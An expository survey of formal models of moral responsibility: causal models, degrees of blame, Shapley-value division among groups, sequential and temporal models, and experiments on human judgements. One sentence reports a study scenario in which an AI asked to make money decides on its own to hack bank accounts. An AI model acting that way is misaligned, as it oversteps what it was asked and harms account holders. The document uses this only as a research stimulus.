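# Formal models of moral responsibility for sequences of actions and groups of agents, and the cost of using them

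## What a formal model of moral responsibility contains

A formal model of moral responsibility describes a situation mathematically so that a person or program can compute who is to blame for an outcome, and how much. It contains what the agents did, what else they could have done, what they believed at the time, and how the outcome depended on their actions. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a doctor, a committee member or a self-driving car.

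People needed judgements of moral responsibility in ethics and law long before anyone tried to compute them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that autonomous vehicles and other AI agents now give computer scientists a reason to want them too. Researchers take many of their test cases from philosophy and look for formal definitions that give sensible answers on them.

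Most of the definitions share a basic structure, which Beckers (2023) sets out in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* as three conditions: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other action would have let them avoid being responsible. The belief condition explains why nobody blames a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by turning on a light. The control condition raises the old problem of free will, which the formal literature mostly avoids. Beckers counts any action that results from the correct running of an AI system's program as under the system's control, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents have choices. That leaves causes and beliefs for the model to represent. The three conditions don't cover everything people ordinarily call responsibility. A ship's captain, for example, answers for everything that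 happens on board, including events that the captain did nothing to cause.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The causal part usually takes the form of a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate it with a story about a bottle. Suzy throws a rock at the bottle and shatters it. Billy stands by with a rock of his own and will throw if she does not. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let BT do the same for Billy, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are:

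BT = 1 − ST

BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, and 0 otherwise

Nothing in the story explains why Suzy throws, so whether she throws is an input to the model. The values of a model's inputs make up its context. In the context where Suzy throws, the equations have exactly one solution: ST = 1, BT = 0, BS = 1. A model always has exactly one solution in each context if no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, because one can then solve for each variable after the ones it depends on.

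An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its usual equation, while every other equation still holds. If we intervene to set ST = 0, Billy throws, so BT = 1 and the bottle shatters anyway. This is a problem for the simplest account of causation, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that test, Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break.

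Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing some variables to be held at their actual values. Billy did not throw. If one sets ST to 0 and keeps BT at 0, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw counts as an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about this outcome in this case. The full definition has three clauses. First, the cause and the outcome both happened. Second, there is some set of variables such that, with those variables held at their actual values, changing the cause would have prevented the outcome. Third, no smaller part of the cause satisfies the first two clauses. The third clause excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

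The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose Billy also throws, but Suzy's rock arrives first. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, show that in a model with only the three variables above, and no equation linking the two throws, both children are causes of the breakage. If the modeller adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, with Billy's rock hitting only if Suzy's does not, Billy is no longer a cause.

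Researchers also disagree about how to define causation. In an example Beckers takes from Halpern and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. Suppose A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. A plainly did not cause the death. But if C's rule is to shoot exactly when B does not, the Halpern–Pearl definition makes A's loading part of a cause. Beckers thinks this small change should make no difference. He prefers to define a cause as a necessary member of some set of events sufficient for the outcome, and he also requires that the event made a difference along the causal path. The disagreement matters little here, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner built their other definitions so that another counterfactual account of causation can be substituted.

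### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, and responsibility does not seem to be. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each supporter helped to cause the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than a supporter in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern capture this by counting. The degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. In the 6–5 vote any one supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other supporters would have to switch sides to bring the count to 6–5, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. At 1001–0 it falls to 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser gets 0, because that vote did not cause the victory. (For this purpose they use an earlier version of the definition of cause, in which one may alter the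 other variables as well as hold them at their actual values. The alterations are what k counts.)

These degrees assume that everyone knows the facts and how the world works. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility given their beliefs before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and exactly one rifle, nobody knows which, holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each thinks any rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

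Neither number depends on what an agent intended or on whether the alternatives were any better. Chockler and Halpern leave these out on purpose, and say that moral judgement needs them. For example, Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### Blameworthiness

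The definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also considers the agent's alternatives and what the agent would give up by taking them. It represents the agent's beliefs as a probability for each causal setting the agent considers possible, where a causal setting is a causal model together with a context. These probabilities cover uncertainty about both the context and the model's equations. For example, a doctor may be unsure whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is part of the context, and whether a drug is dangerous to such patients, which depends on the equations. The agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete course of events according to how good it would be.

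Suppose the agent did a and could have done a′, and let φ be the bad outcome. Write P(φ | a) for the probability, by the agent's lights, that φ results if one intervenes to make the action a. The drop in probability that the other action would have brought is

δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′))

If the agent could not have made φ any less likely, δ is 0 and the agent is not to blame for φ. δ is always specific to a particular outcome. In one of the paper's cases, six people die if the agent leaves a lever alone; if the agent pulls it, five die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has δ = 0 for the five deaths and δ = 0.8 for the sixth.

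On its own δ is too harsh. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, and did not. Here δ is 1, the largest value it can take, yet few people would blame Bob. So each action also has an expected cost c, which covers such things as effort, time, distress and danger. The cost is the utility that the action would lose, on average over the settings the agent considers possible, compared with what would have happened by default. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is then

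db = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The number N determines how much costs count. It must be larger than the cost of any available action, but is otherwise a matter of judgement and may differ from case to case. When N is very large, the fraction is close to 1 and costs hardly matter. When N is only just above the cost of a very expensive alternative, and the action taken cost nothing, the fraction is close to 0, which is how Bob escapes blame. If the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and cost does not reduce the blame. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value of db across all the alternatives.

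For example, suppose Alfred is walking to work without his umbrella. He thinks that it will rain with probability 0.5, and that going back for the umbrella would make him late with probability 0.5, whatever the weather. Being on time is worth 2 to him and arriving dry is worth 3. He goes back, and he is late. The question is how blameworthy he is for being late.

There are four settings, each with probability 0.25. Costs are measured against a default in which Alfred fetches the umbrella when it is going to rain and walks on when it is not. Alfred does not know whether it will rain.

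| Setting | By default he | Utility by default | Utility if he goes back | Utility if he walks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going back makes him late, no rain | walks on | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Going back makes him late, rain | goes back | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Going back does not make him late, no rain | walks on | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Going back does not make him late, rain | goes back | 5 | 5 | 2 |

If he goes back he is late in two of the four settings, and if he walks on he is late in none, so δ = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Going back loses 2 units against the default in the top row and nothing elsewhere, which gives an expected cost of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Walking on loses 1 unit in the second row and 3 in the fourth, so its expected cost is 0.25 × 4 = 1. With N = 2,

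db = 0.5 × (2 − (1 − 0.5)) / 2 = 0.375

Alfred raised his chance of being late by a half, and his blameworthiness is discounted by a quarter because the punctual alternative carried a risk of a soaking. With N = 10, the discount almost disappears and his blameworthiness rises to 0.475. A different default would leave the difference between the two costs at 0.5 in this example, because the default enters both costs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The default does affect the size of each cost, and therefore which values of N are allowed. Neither action has a negative cost here because this default is the best choice in every row.

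The probabilities may differ from the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe that the drive home is safe, and a lazy doctor may never have read the warning about a drug's effect on heart patients. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person ought to have had. The formula can be used with any probability distribution and doesn't determine which one is right.

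Blameworthiness is also only one ingredient of moral responsibility. It is assessed as of the moment of choice, so it is the same whether or not the bad outcome occurs, while causation concerns what did occur. Intention is another ingredient. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. In the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That person is fully blameworthy, in the technical sense, for the one death, but did not intend it, since they would have pulled the lever even if the one had survived.

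There is a serious dispute about agents who could not have changed anything. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined that Black wants Smith dead and will persuade Jones to shoot him if Jones does not act first. Jones, for his own reasons, poisons Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, then δ is 0 and so is Jones's blameworthiness, although he caused the death and meant to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and add that in real life such certainty is hardly ever justified, so some blame will normally remain. Beckers does not accept it. On his view, someone who knows that the outcome is coming anyway, and still chooses to be the one who causes it, is responsible. He therefore adds a second term to the measure:

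degree of responsibility = (drop in the probability of the outcome) + α × (drop in the probability of causing it)

The comparison is with the action that makes the outcome least likely or, if several actions tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. Negative values of the second term count as 0, and an agent whose action did not cause the outcome gets 0 overall. This seems closer to ordinary judgement about cases like Jones's. But it requires choosing another weight, α, and computing probabilities of causation, which are harder to obtain than probabilities of outcomes.

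### Time, groups and the Shapley value

Everything so far concerns one choice at one moment. Models with time replace the single action variable with a set of states and rules for moving between them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a typical version, in which all agents act simultaneously in each state and their combined actions fix the probability of each possible next state. A history is a sequence of states and actions that occurred or could occur. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it may face. The rule may involve chance. For example, a driver's strategy could be to brake with probability 0.9 at every junction. A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, including the set of all agents and the empty set.

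When several agents bring about an outcome together, one needs a way to divide the responsibility. The usual tool comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it to share out the gains from working together. Let there be n agents, and let v(J) be a number attached to each coalition J. The Shapley value of agent i is

Sh(i) = Σ [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(J with i) − v(J) )

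where the sum runs over all coalitions J that do not contain i, and |J| is the number of agents in J. The formula is easier to grasp as a story. The agents enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each adds something to the value of the group already there. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the agents who come in before i are exactly the members of J.

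Mu and Najib apply it to two cars that approach a snowy junction at right angles. If a car brakes, there is still a chance that it will not stop: 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. They collide if neither stops. In fact neither driver brakes. To find v(J), let the members of J do what they actually did, and let everyone else do whatever makes a crash least likely. With both cars in the coalition the crash is certain, so v = 1. With only the first car in it, the second brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6. With only the second, the first brakes and fails with probability 0.2. With nobody in it both brake, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Hence

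first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work, so its failure to use them made more difference. The two shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both cars had done their best, and it is assigned to neither car. Mu and Najib present this as a measure of causal responsibility, not moral responsibility.

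Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide moral blame, with v(J) as the degree of blameworthiness of the group J. They justify this with three axioms. All of the group's blame should go to its members (efficiency); renaming the agents should change nothing (symmetry); and an agent who contributes at least as much to every coalition in one scenario as in another should get at least as much blame in the first (strong monotonicity). H. P. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule with all these properties. Shapley's own axioms were slightly different. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, where linearity means that an agent's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each.

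The efficiency axiom is probably the weak point. The philosopher D. E. Cooper compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that if some collective wrongs are like that, Cooper would reject the axiom, and the uniqueness proof would then not apply to those wrongs.

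### Complexity classes

The Shapley formula can also be hard to compute for large groups, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added agent. With 20 agents, each share is a sum of 524,288 terms. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and a few of these classes recur in the literature on responsibility.

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and such problems count as tractable.
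- NP contains the problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take far longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems for which checking a proposed solution may itself take exponential time, and the hardest of them provably have no polynomial-time method.
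- A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

Each of the first three classes lies inside the next. All of these classes describe the worst case, and particular inputs may be much easier. The difficulty of a problem also depends on what counts as the input. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that their degree of blameworthiness can be computed in time polynomial in the number of causal settings and the number of actions, but 30 independent yes-or-no uncertainties already produce more than a billion settings.

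### Richer models and their price

In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that their framework would not change with several agents, or with sequences of actions that follow a strategy. The notation can express these cases, but the calculation becomes much larger. An agent with two options in each of 20 situations has 2²⁰ deterministic strategies, a little over a million, and finding the largest value of db means taking the maximum over all of them. Someone also has to supply the probabilities and utilities for every history those strategies could produce.

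Modeling sequences of actions and several interacting agents calls for a richer formal system than modeling one choice. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed such systems, but they have tended to concentrate on drawing the right distinctions and to leave aside tractability and knowledge acquisition (getting the facts, probabilities and values from experts or data). Smaller models are more tractable and need less of this information, and programs can even learn parts of them from data, but they describe much less.

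Friedenberg and Halpern write that a complete causal description of how a group might come to coordinate "may be prohibitively difficult, if not impossible", and they instead assign a single cost to each result of coordination. They also restrict themselves to one action per agent and leave sequences of actions to future work. Mu and Najib prove that model checking, or deciding by computer whether a given formula is true in a given model, is in PSPACE for their logic of responsibility, provided that strategies depend only on the current state. They assume the chances of 0.2 and 0.6 that the cars in their example will fail to stop.

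## What is lost with one agent and one action

A richer model is worth the extra work only if the simple one gives wrong answers in cases that matter. The clearest cases involve groups. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, decides that his own catch makes no difference, and overfishes too, so all the fish are dead by the end of the year.

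Under the single-agent definition, hardly anyone is to blame. Each fisherman believed the fish would almost certainly die whatever he did, so δ, the amount by which his restraint would have lowered that probability, is close to 0. He can't be faulted for that belief, since he predicted exactly what happened. Yet the fishermen together could have saved the lake. When several people's contributions combine, outcomes often have more causes than they need, and Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, call such outcomes a difficult problem for counterfactual theories in general.

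### Blame for a group

Friedenberg and Halpern keep the shape of the single-agent formula and change what it compares. Instead of two actions, they compare two epistemic states, which are probability distributions over causal settings. E₁ describes how things stood. E₂ describes how things would have stood after some attempt at coordination. For example, the fishermen might have installed sensors to record every catch, after which fisherman i would overfish with some lower probability pᵢ. The drop in the probability of the bad outcome φ is

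δ = max(0, P₁(φ) − P₂(φ))

and the blameworthiness of a group J relative to E₂ is

gb(J) = δ × (N − max(c(J, E₂) − c(J, E₁), 0)) / N

Here c(J, E) is the cost to the members of J of bringing about E, including the effort of coordinating and the expected cost of what they then do. As before, N sets how much costs count. The group's overall blameworthiness is the largest value of gb(J) over all alternatives that J could have reached at finite cost. A group that could not have coordinated on anything different has blameworthiness 0. A larger group is always at least as blameworthy as any group inside it, because it could have carried out the smaller group's plan.

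The cost of coordination largely determines how much the group is to blame. If no two fishermen speak the same language, any joint plan has a very high cost, the fraction is close to 0, and the group is hardly to blame. If they could have imposed an effective fine on overfishing at low cost, the fraction and the blame are both close to 1. The blame depends on whether they could have imposed the fine and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to.

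The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Suppose that coordination costs nothing and always works. Any 91 of the fishermen could then have saved the lake, so the group has blameworthiness 1, and by symmetry each fisherman's share is 1/100. The shares now add up to the whole of the blame, but each is still very small, as it must be when 100 people divide a total of 1 equally. Someone who thinks that each fisherman is gravely to blame needs a method that does not divide a fixed total. Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, an injured party may recover all the damages from any one of the guilty parties, but Friedenberg and Halpern think that this rule reflects considerations other than blameworthiness.

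### A committee that fails to pass a bill

In one worked example, a committee of seven is considering a bill that needs four votes to pass. All the members agree that the bill ought to pass, but a member may gain something by voting no, such as favor with constituents, as long as the bill still passes. Five members vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 voted no. She believed each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed any n members could put social pressure on the committee, at a total cost of 100n, and raise everyone's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000.

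If nobody coordinates, the bill passes when at least four of the other six vote yes, which has probability 0.544. If all seven apply pressure, each of the six votes yes with probability 0.95 and the bill passes with probability 0.998. So δ is 0.453, at a cost of 700. Friedenberg and Halpern do not state N, but N = 5,000 reproduces their figures:

gb(everyone) = 0.453 × (5000 − 700) / 5000 = 0.390

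The best plan for the full committee does not change Member 1's own vote, because by then changing it would add almost nothing to the bill's chances and would cost 2,000.

Member 1's share is again the average of what she adds when the members enter a room in random order. If she enters first, she adds 0.196, because her best plan when alone is to apply a little pressure and also change her vote. If she enters second, she adds 0.115, and in later positions she adds 0.077, 0.059, 0.039, 0.020 and, if she is last, 0.003. The average is 0.073, less than half the blameworthiness of 0.196 she would have if considered alone. Accounting for the group can therefore raise or lower an agent's blame compared with the single-agent model.

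The other members vary one belief or action at a time.

| Member | Difference from Member 1 | Blame of the group | Blame of the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her own vote costs 500, not 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds 3n points, not 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150n, not 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | the others vote yes with probability 0.4, not 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
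| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Most of the changes are as expected. Member 2 is more to blame because she could have changed her vote more easily. Member 6, who voted for the bill, is only slightly to blame, for not pressing the others. More surprisingly, Member 3 is more to blame even though the group is less to blame. She thinks pressure is less effective, and when the group has no good way to change the outcome together, more depends on her single vote.

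Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the numbers in the last column do not add up to the blame of any one group. The shares are guaranteed to add up to the total only within a row. Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that a group has its own epistemic state, and allow the use of either one member's beliefs or those that society thinks reasonable. Somebody therefore has to choose which beliefs to use before the formula can divide blame among people who disagreed about the facts.

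### Who chooses first

None of this depends on the order in which the members act, but in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), that order determines whether anyone is responsible at all. Under the paper's strict definition, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it occurs and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

Two factories, A and B, stand on a river, and 15 kg of pollutant will kill the fish. If A has 20 kg to dump and B has 10 kg, and both dump, only A is responsible, since only A could have ensured the fish lived. If each has 10 kg and both dump, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each has 20 kg, either factory can kill the fish alone, so neither can guarantee that they live. If the factories then choose at the same moment, the fish die in three of the possible outcomes,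 and nobody is responsible in any of them. Such cases make up the responsibility gap.

Suppose instead that B chooses second and knows what A has done.

| A dumps | B dumps | Responsible if they choose at once | Responsible if B chooses second |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | nobody | B |
| yes | no | nobody | nobody |
| yes | yes | nobody | nobody |

Once A has held back, B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it dumps. The gap shrinks from three outcomes to two. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules do something similar. A give-way sign puts the drivers' decisions in order, so that a particular driver can be held responsible after an accident.

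In the two remaining outcomes A dumped. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, but by holding back it could have guaranteed that, if they died, B would be responsible. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In the same way, a conference reviewer who fails to review a paper is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the gap. One can repeat the step, and they prove that when n agents each choose once, in turn, some agent is always responsible at some order up to n. (Computing whether a given order is enough can be very hard.)

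The usual alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. Suppose a third factory, C, also has 20 kg and chooses last, and that A holds back while B and C dump. That approach blames B and C together, so each can blame the other, whereas second-order responsibility identifies only B.

Many readers will feel that a factory that pours a lethal dose into a river is plainly responsible for what follows, and the gap does depend on requiring a guarantee. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, if A thought that B would dump with probability q even if A held back, then A's δ is 1 − q, so A is to blame unless it was sure that B would dump anyway. As q approaches 1, δ approaches 0 and the fishermen's problem returns. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) adds a second kind of responsibility, for seeing to an outcome. An agent has it if the agent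 could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and made the choice that removed the last chance of avoiding the outcome. By that definition, A is responsible whenever it goes first and dumps.

The effect of order is harder to dismiss, because it can change who is responsible. Shi uses the rules for clemency in Montana, where a board had to recommend clemency before the Governor could grant it. Suppose the Board is in favour and the Governor refuses. The Governor could have freed the prisoner, so he is responsible, in the strict sense, for the prisoner staying in prison. If the Governor had to decide first, the same refusal would not make him responsible, since the Board might still have blocked the release. A one-shot model can imitate this to some extent by giving whoever moves second the right beliefs about the earlier choice. But the modeller then has to work out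 by hand what each agent knew and could still do, which a model of the sequence would compute.

### Whether people's judgements follow order and group structure

Experiments suggest that the order of actions affects people's judgments of responsibility mainly through what it lets each agent know. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, showed 41 participants the results of 32 teams in an invented sport. Each team had three athletes, who performed one after another and scored between 0 and 10 each. The team qualified for the Olympics if its total reached 15. Later athletes knew the earlier scores. Participants then rated each athlete's blame or credit from 0 to 10. In some teams the first two athletes had already decided the result, either by scoring 4 or less between them, which made qualifying impossible, or by reaching 15.

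The clearest comparison is within teams whose three athletes had identical scores, because those athletes differed only in position. If the team had already lost before the third athlete's turn, she received about 2 points less blame than her teammates. If the result was still open, she received about as much blame as they did. When the team won, she received 2.8 points less credit than her teammates if it had already qualified, and 0.7 points less if it had not.

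A second experiment, with 78 new participants, differed only in that the athletes did not know one another's scores. The third athlete's discount disappeared in the teams with identical scores, whether participants learned that the athletes had competed in turn or all at once. So participants in the first experiment seem to have excused the third athlete because she knew that her effort could not matter. A formal model can capture this only if it tracks what each agent knows at each point.

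Another finding fits the blameworthiness formula less well. When the team had already certainly lost, the third athlete could not change the result, so her δ was 0. Participants still blamed her more for a low score than for a high one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a performance would have mattered in similar situations, which is closer to Chockler and Halpern's counting of changes. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) uses the same idea in its account of blame in groups, which builds on whether an agent was pivotal, that is, could have changed the outcome alone. But the sports data also fit a simpler explanation, that people start from the score and adjust a little for circumstances. The athletes also all did the same task, so the experiments do not show how people allow for harder or more important roles.

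Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied a longer sequence with two different kinds of agent. A human and an AI share a car that has to cross a small grid of streets before time runs out. The human knows about road closures and the AI knows about congestion. At a random moment the AI asks whether the human wants to change who is driving, and whoever then has control drives for the rest of the trip. Fifty participants judged eight pairs of trips, and all 16 trips ended late. The journey was the same within each pair, but the opposite decision about who should drive would have brought the car there on time in only one of the two trips.

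Their model of the human's responsibility is

r = α₁ + α₂e + α₃s + α₄es

where e is the probability, given what the human believed, of making the other decision, s is the probability that the other decision would have succeeded, and the α's are weights fitted to the data. Its predictions correlated with the average judgement for each trip at 0.83, against 0.38 for a model that uses only how long the human drove. For the AI the ranking reversed. Driving time alone correlated with the judgements at 0.96, and the researchers' own model, which also uses counterfactuals, reached 0.64, although judgements of the AI varied little from trip to trip.

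The evidence for counterfactual thinking is weaker than the 0.83 suggests. Within pairs, participants gave the human about 6.5 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other decision would have worked (95% interval −0.8 to 13.8). In cross-validation, a model with only e did nearly as well as the full model, and a model with only s did worst of the six that Tsirtsis and colleagues compared. The driving-time model was the best fit for 21 of the 50 individual participants, and the full model for only three. The study also covers only failures, with at most one change of driver, and the researchers set two of the model's parameters by hand.

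An agent's role in the sequence seems to matter as well. In a study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party asks another to make money, and the other independently decides to hack bank accounts. Participants attributed more causality and blame to the party that did the hacking, whether that was the human or the AI. Together, these experiments support modelling who knew what and who did what at each step, but they give much less support to any particular formula for turning that into a number.

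### Copying the variables over time

One way to keep the simpler framework is to give a structural causal model a copy of every variable for each time step, and a separate action variable for each agent at each step. The equations then describe how each moment depends on the one before. Halpern and Pearl did this in *Causes and Explanations* for an example about a broken bottle, using separate variables for whether something hits the bottle and whether the bottle is shattered at each of three times.

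Copying solves a problem with models that have no explicit time. In such a model, the order in which the rocks arrive is built into the equations, and *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) objects that letting Billy's rock arrive before Suzy's means rewriting the whole model. The equations in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (2025) include delays instead, so a rock Suzy throws at time t arrives n steps later, and one Billy throws arrives k steps later. The context sets the times of the throws, so changing whose rock arrives first requires changing only the inputs. The same framework allows feedback loops, which most work on actual causation excludes.

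*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) takes the idea furthest. It starts from a standard model in which several agents act for a fixed number of steps and each sees only part of the situation. Each step has one variable for the state and one for what the agents observe, and each agent has one for its information and one for its action. Three agents and ten steps need only 80 variables, and each context produces exactly one history. So if the modeller knows in advance who the agents are and when the sequence ends, the objection is largely right. The fishermen, the committee, the factories and the shared car could all have models of this kind.

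Knowledge that changes during the sequence is harder to model, even with all the copies. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim lives if one moves the antidote to the wine and holds the assassin's choice fixed. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

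Their new definition requires that a cause, together with whatever one changes alongside it, contain nothing superfluous. The bodyguard's action is therefore not a cause, because the assassin's action is enough by itself. The definition also allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the alternative history. They tested the older definitions on Goofspiel, a card game in which the players take 12 actions in total. In most plays, the Halpern–Pearl definition violated the information condition for at least two of the 12 actions. Correcting for such violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on how one computes the degrees. The copied variables were adequate here only with extra variables for information and a definition designed for sequences.

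Strategies add a further difficulty because, unlike interventions, they respond to what happens. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives the example of a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals, a driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal is a cause of the safe outcome, since without it the assistant would have driven on. Yet the detector could not have forced a collision by staying silent if the assistant had been free to brake anyway. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions cause an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that all the other agents behave as the equations prescribe. In the factory example, the question is what A could guarantee whatever B does, so that condition is dropped. Trying every possible action of B would answer the question,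 but the equation for B is then not used and the model becomes a game tree. Kerkhove and colleagues build such a tree from the causal model of the car, with 13 states for the detector, the assistant and the driver, who each act once.

Copying also requires a last step. If a debtor has promised to repay a loan some day, a model with ten steps has to treat the promise as broken if the loan is still unpaid at step ten. The standard definition allows only finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, as *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) explains. Relaxing this limit is safe if time moves in separate steps from a first moment, because every chain of dependence then ends somewhere, but it is not safe in general. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, consider the equations X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, and so on without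 end. No variable depends on itself, yet there are two solutions, with every variable at 0 or every variable at 1. Continuous time creates the same problem, because there is always an earlier moment.

A modeller can choose a small time step instead, but must then design approximate equations for each new system and check that the answers do not depend on the step. Peters and Halpern prefer to give up the equations and use generalised models that assign a set of outcomes directly to each context and intervention. These models can represent systems of differential equations, and the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation carries over to them almost unchanged. However, they lose the graph of which variable depends on which, along with many of the tools that use it.

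Finally, the modeller has to list every agent and object before writing any equations. If a new factory opens upstream, the model needs new variables at every time step and new equations for everything they affect. The equations cannot express the general rule that any factory, listed or not, kills the fish if it dumps 15 kg. Such rules need quantifiers like "every" and "some", and *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) lists the lack of them as a fault of structural equations.

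## The case for small models learned from data

A model needs more input from the modeller and more computation when it includes extra time steps, separate beliefs for each committee member, or rules for factories that nobody has built yet. A self-driving car may have only a fraction of a second to choose, and nobody can specify by hand the probabilities for every situation it will meet. A program cannot use a model's fine distinctions if it cannot obtain the model or get an answer from it in time.

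Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, start from these two problems. They point out that researchers usually illustrate definitions of responsibility with small examples made up by an expert, while a real system may involve hundreds or thousands of variables. They use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness instead of proposing a new definition, and ask how a program could learn the model it requires from data and then compute it quickly.

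Machine learning gets its knowledge from data, which rich logical theories mostly do not, but it mainly handles simple classification tasks. In *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Ethical AI*, Belle (2022) proposes starting with models that programs can both learn and query efficiently, then enriching them. He accepts that sequences of actions and groups of agents will eventually need richer systems, but warns that adopting the existing ones would make learning and querying difficult again.

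Working in this order also lets researchers check a model's assumptions against data. In one of Hammond and Belle's experiments, fitting a small model to data suggested that one of its assumptions was false. Researchers can't make this kind of discovery with a rich model whose probabilities somebody chose for an example.

### How the circuits work

A full table of probabilities for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ rows. Tractable probabilistic models avoid the table by storing the distribution as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. Hammond and Belle use probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which are circuits whose structure encodes logical constraints.

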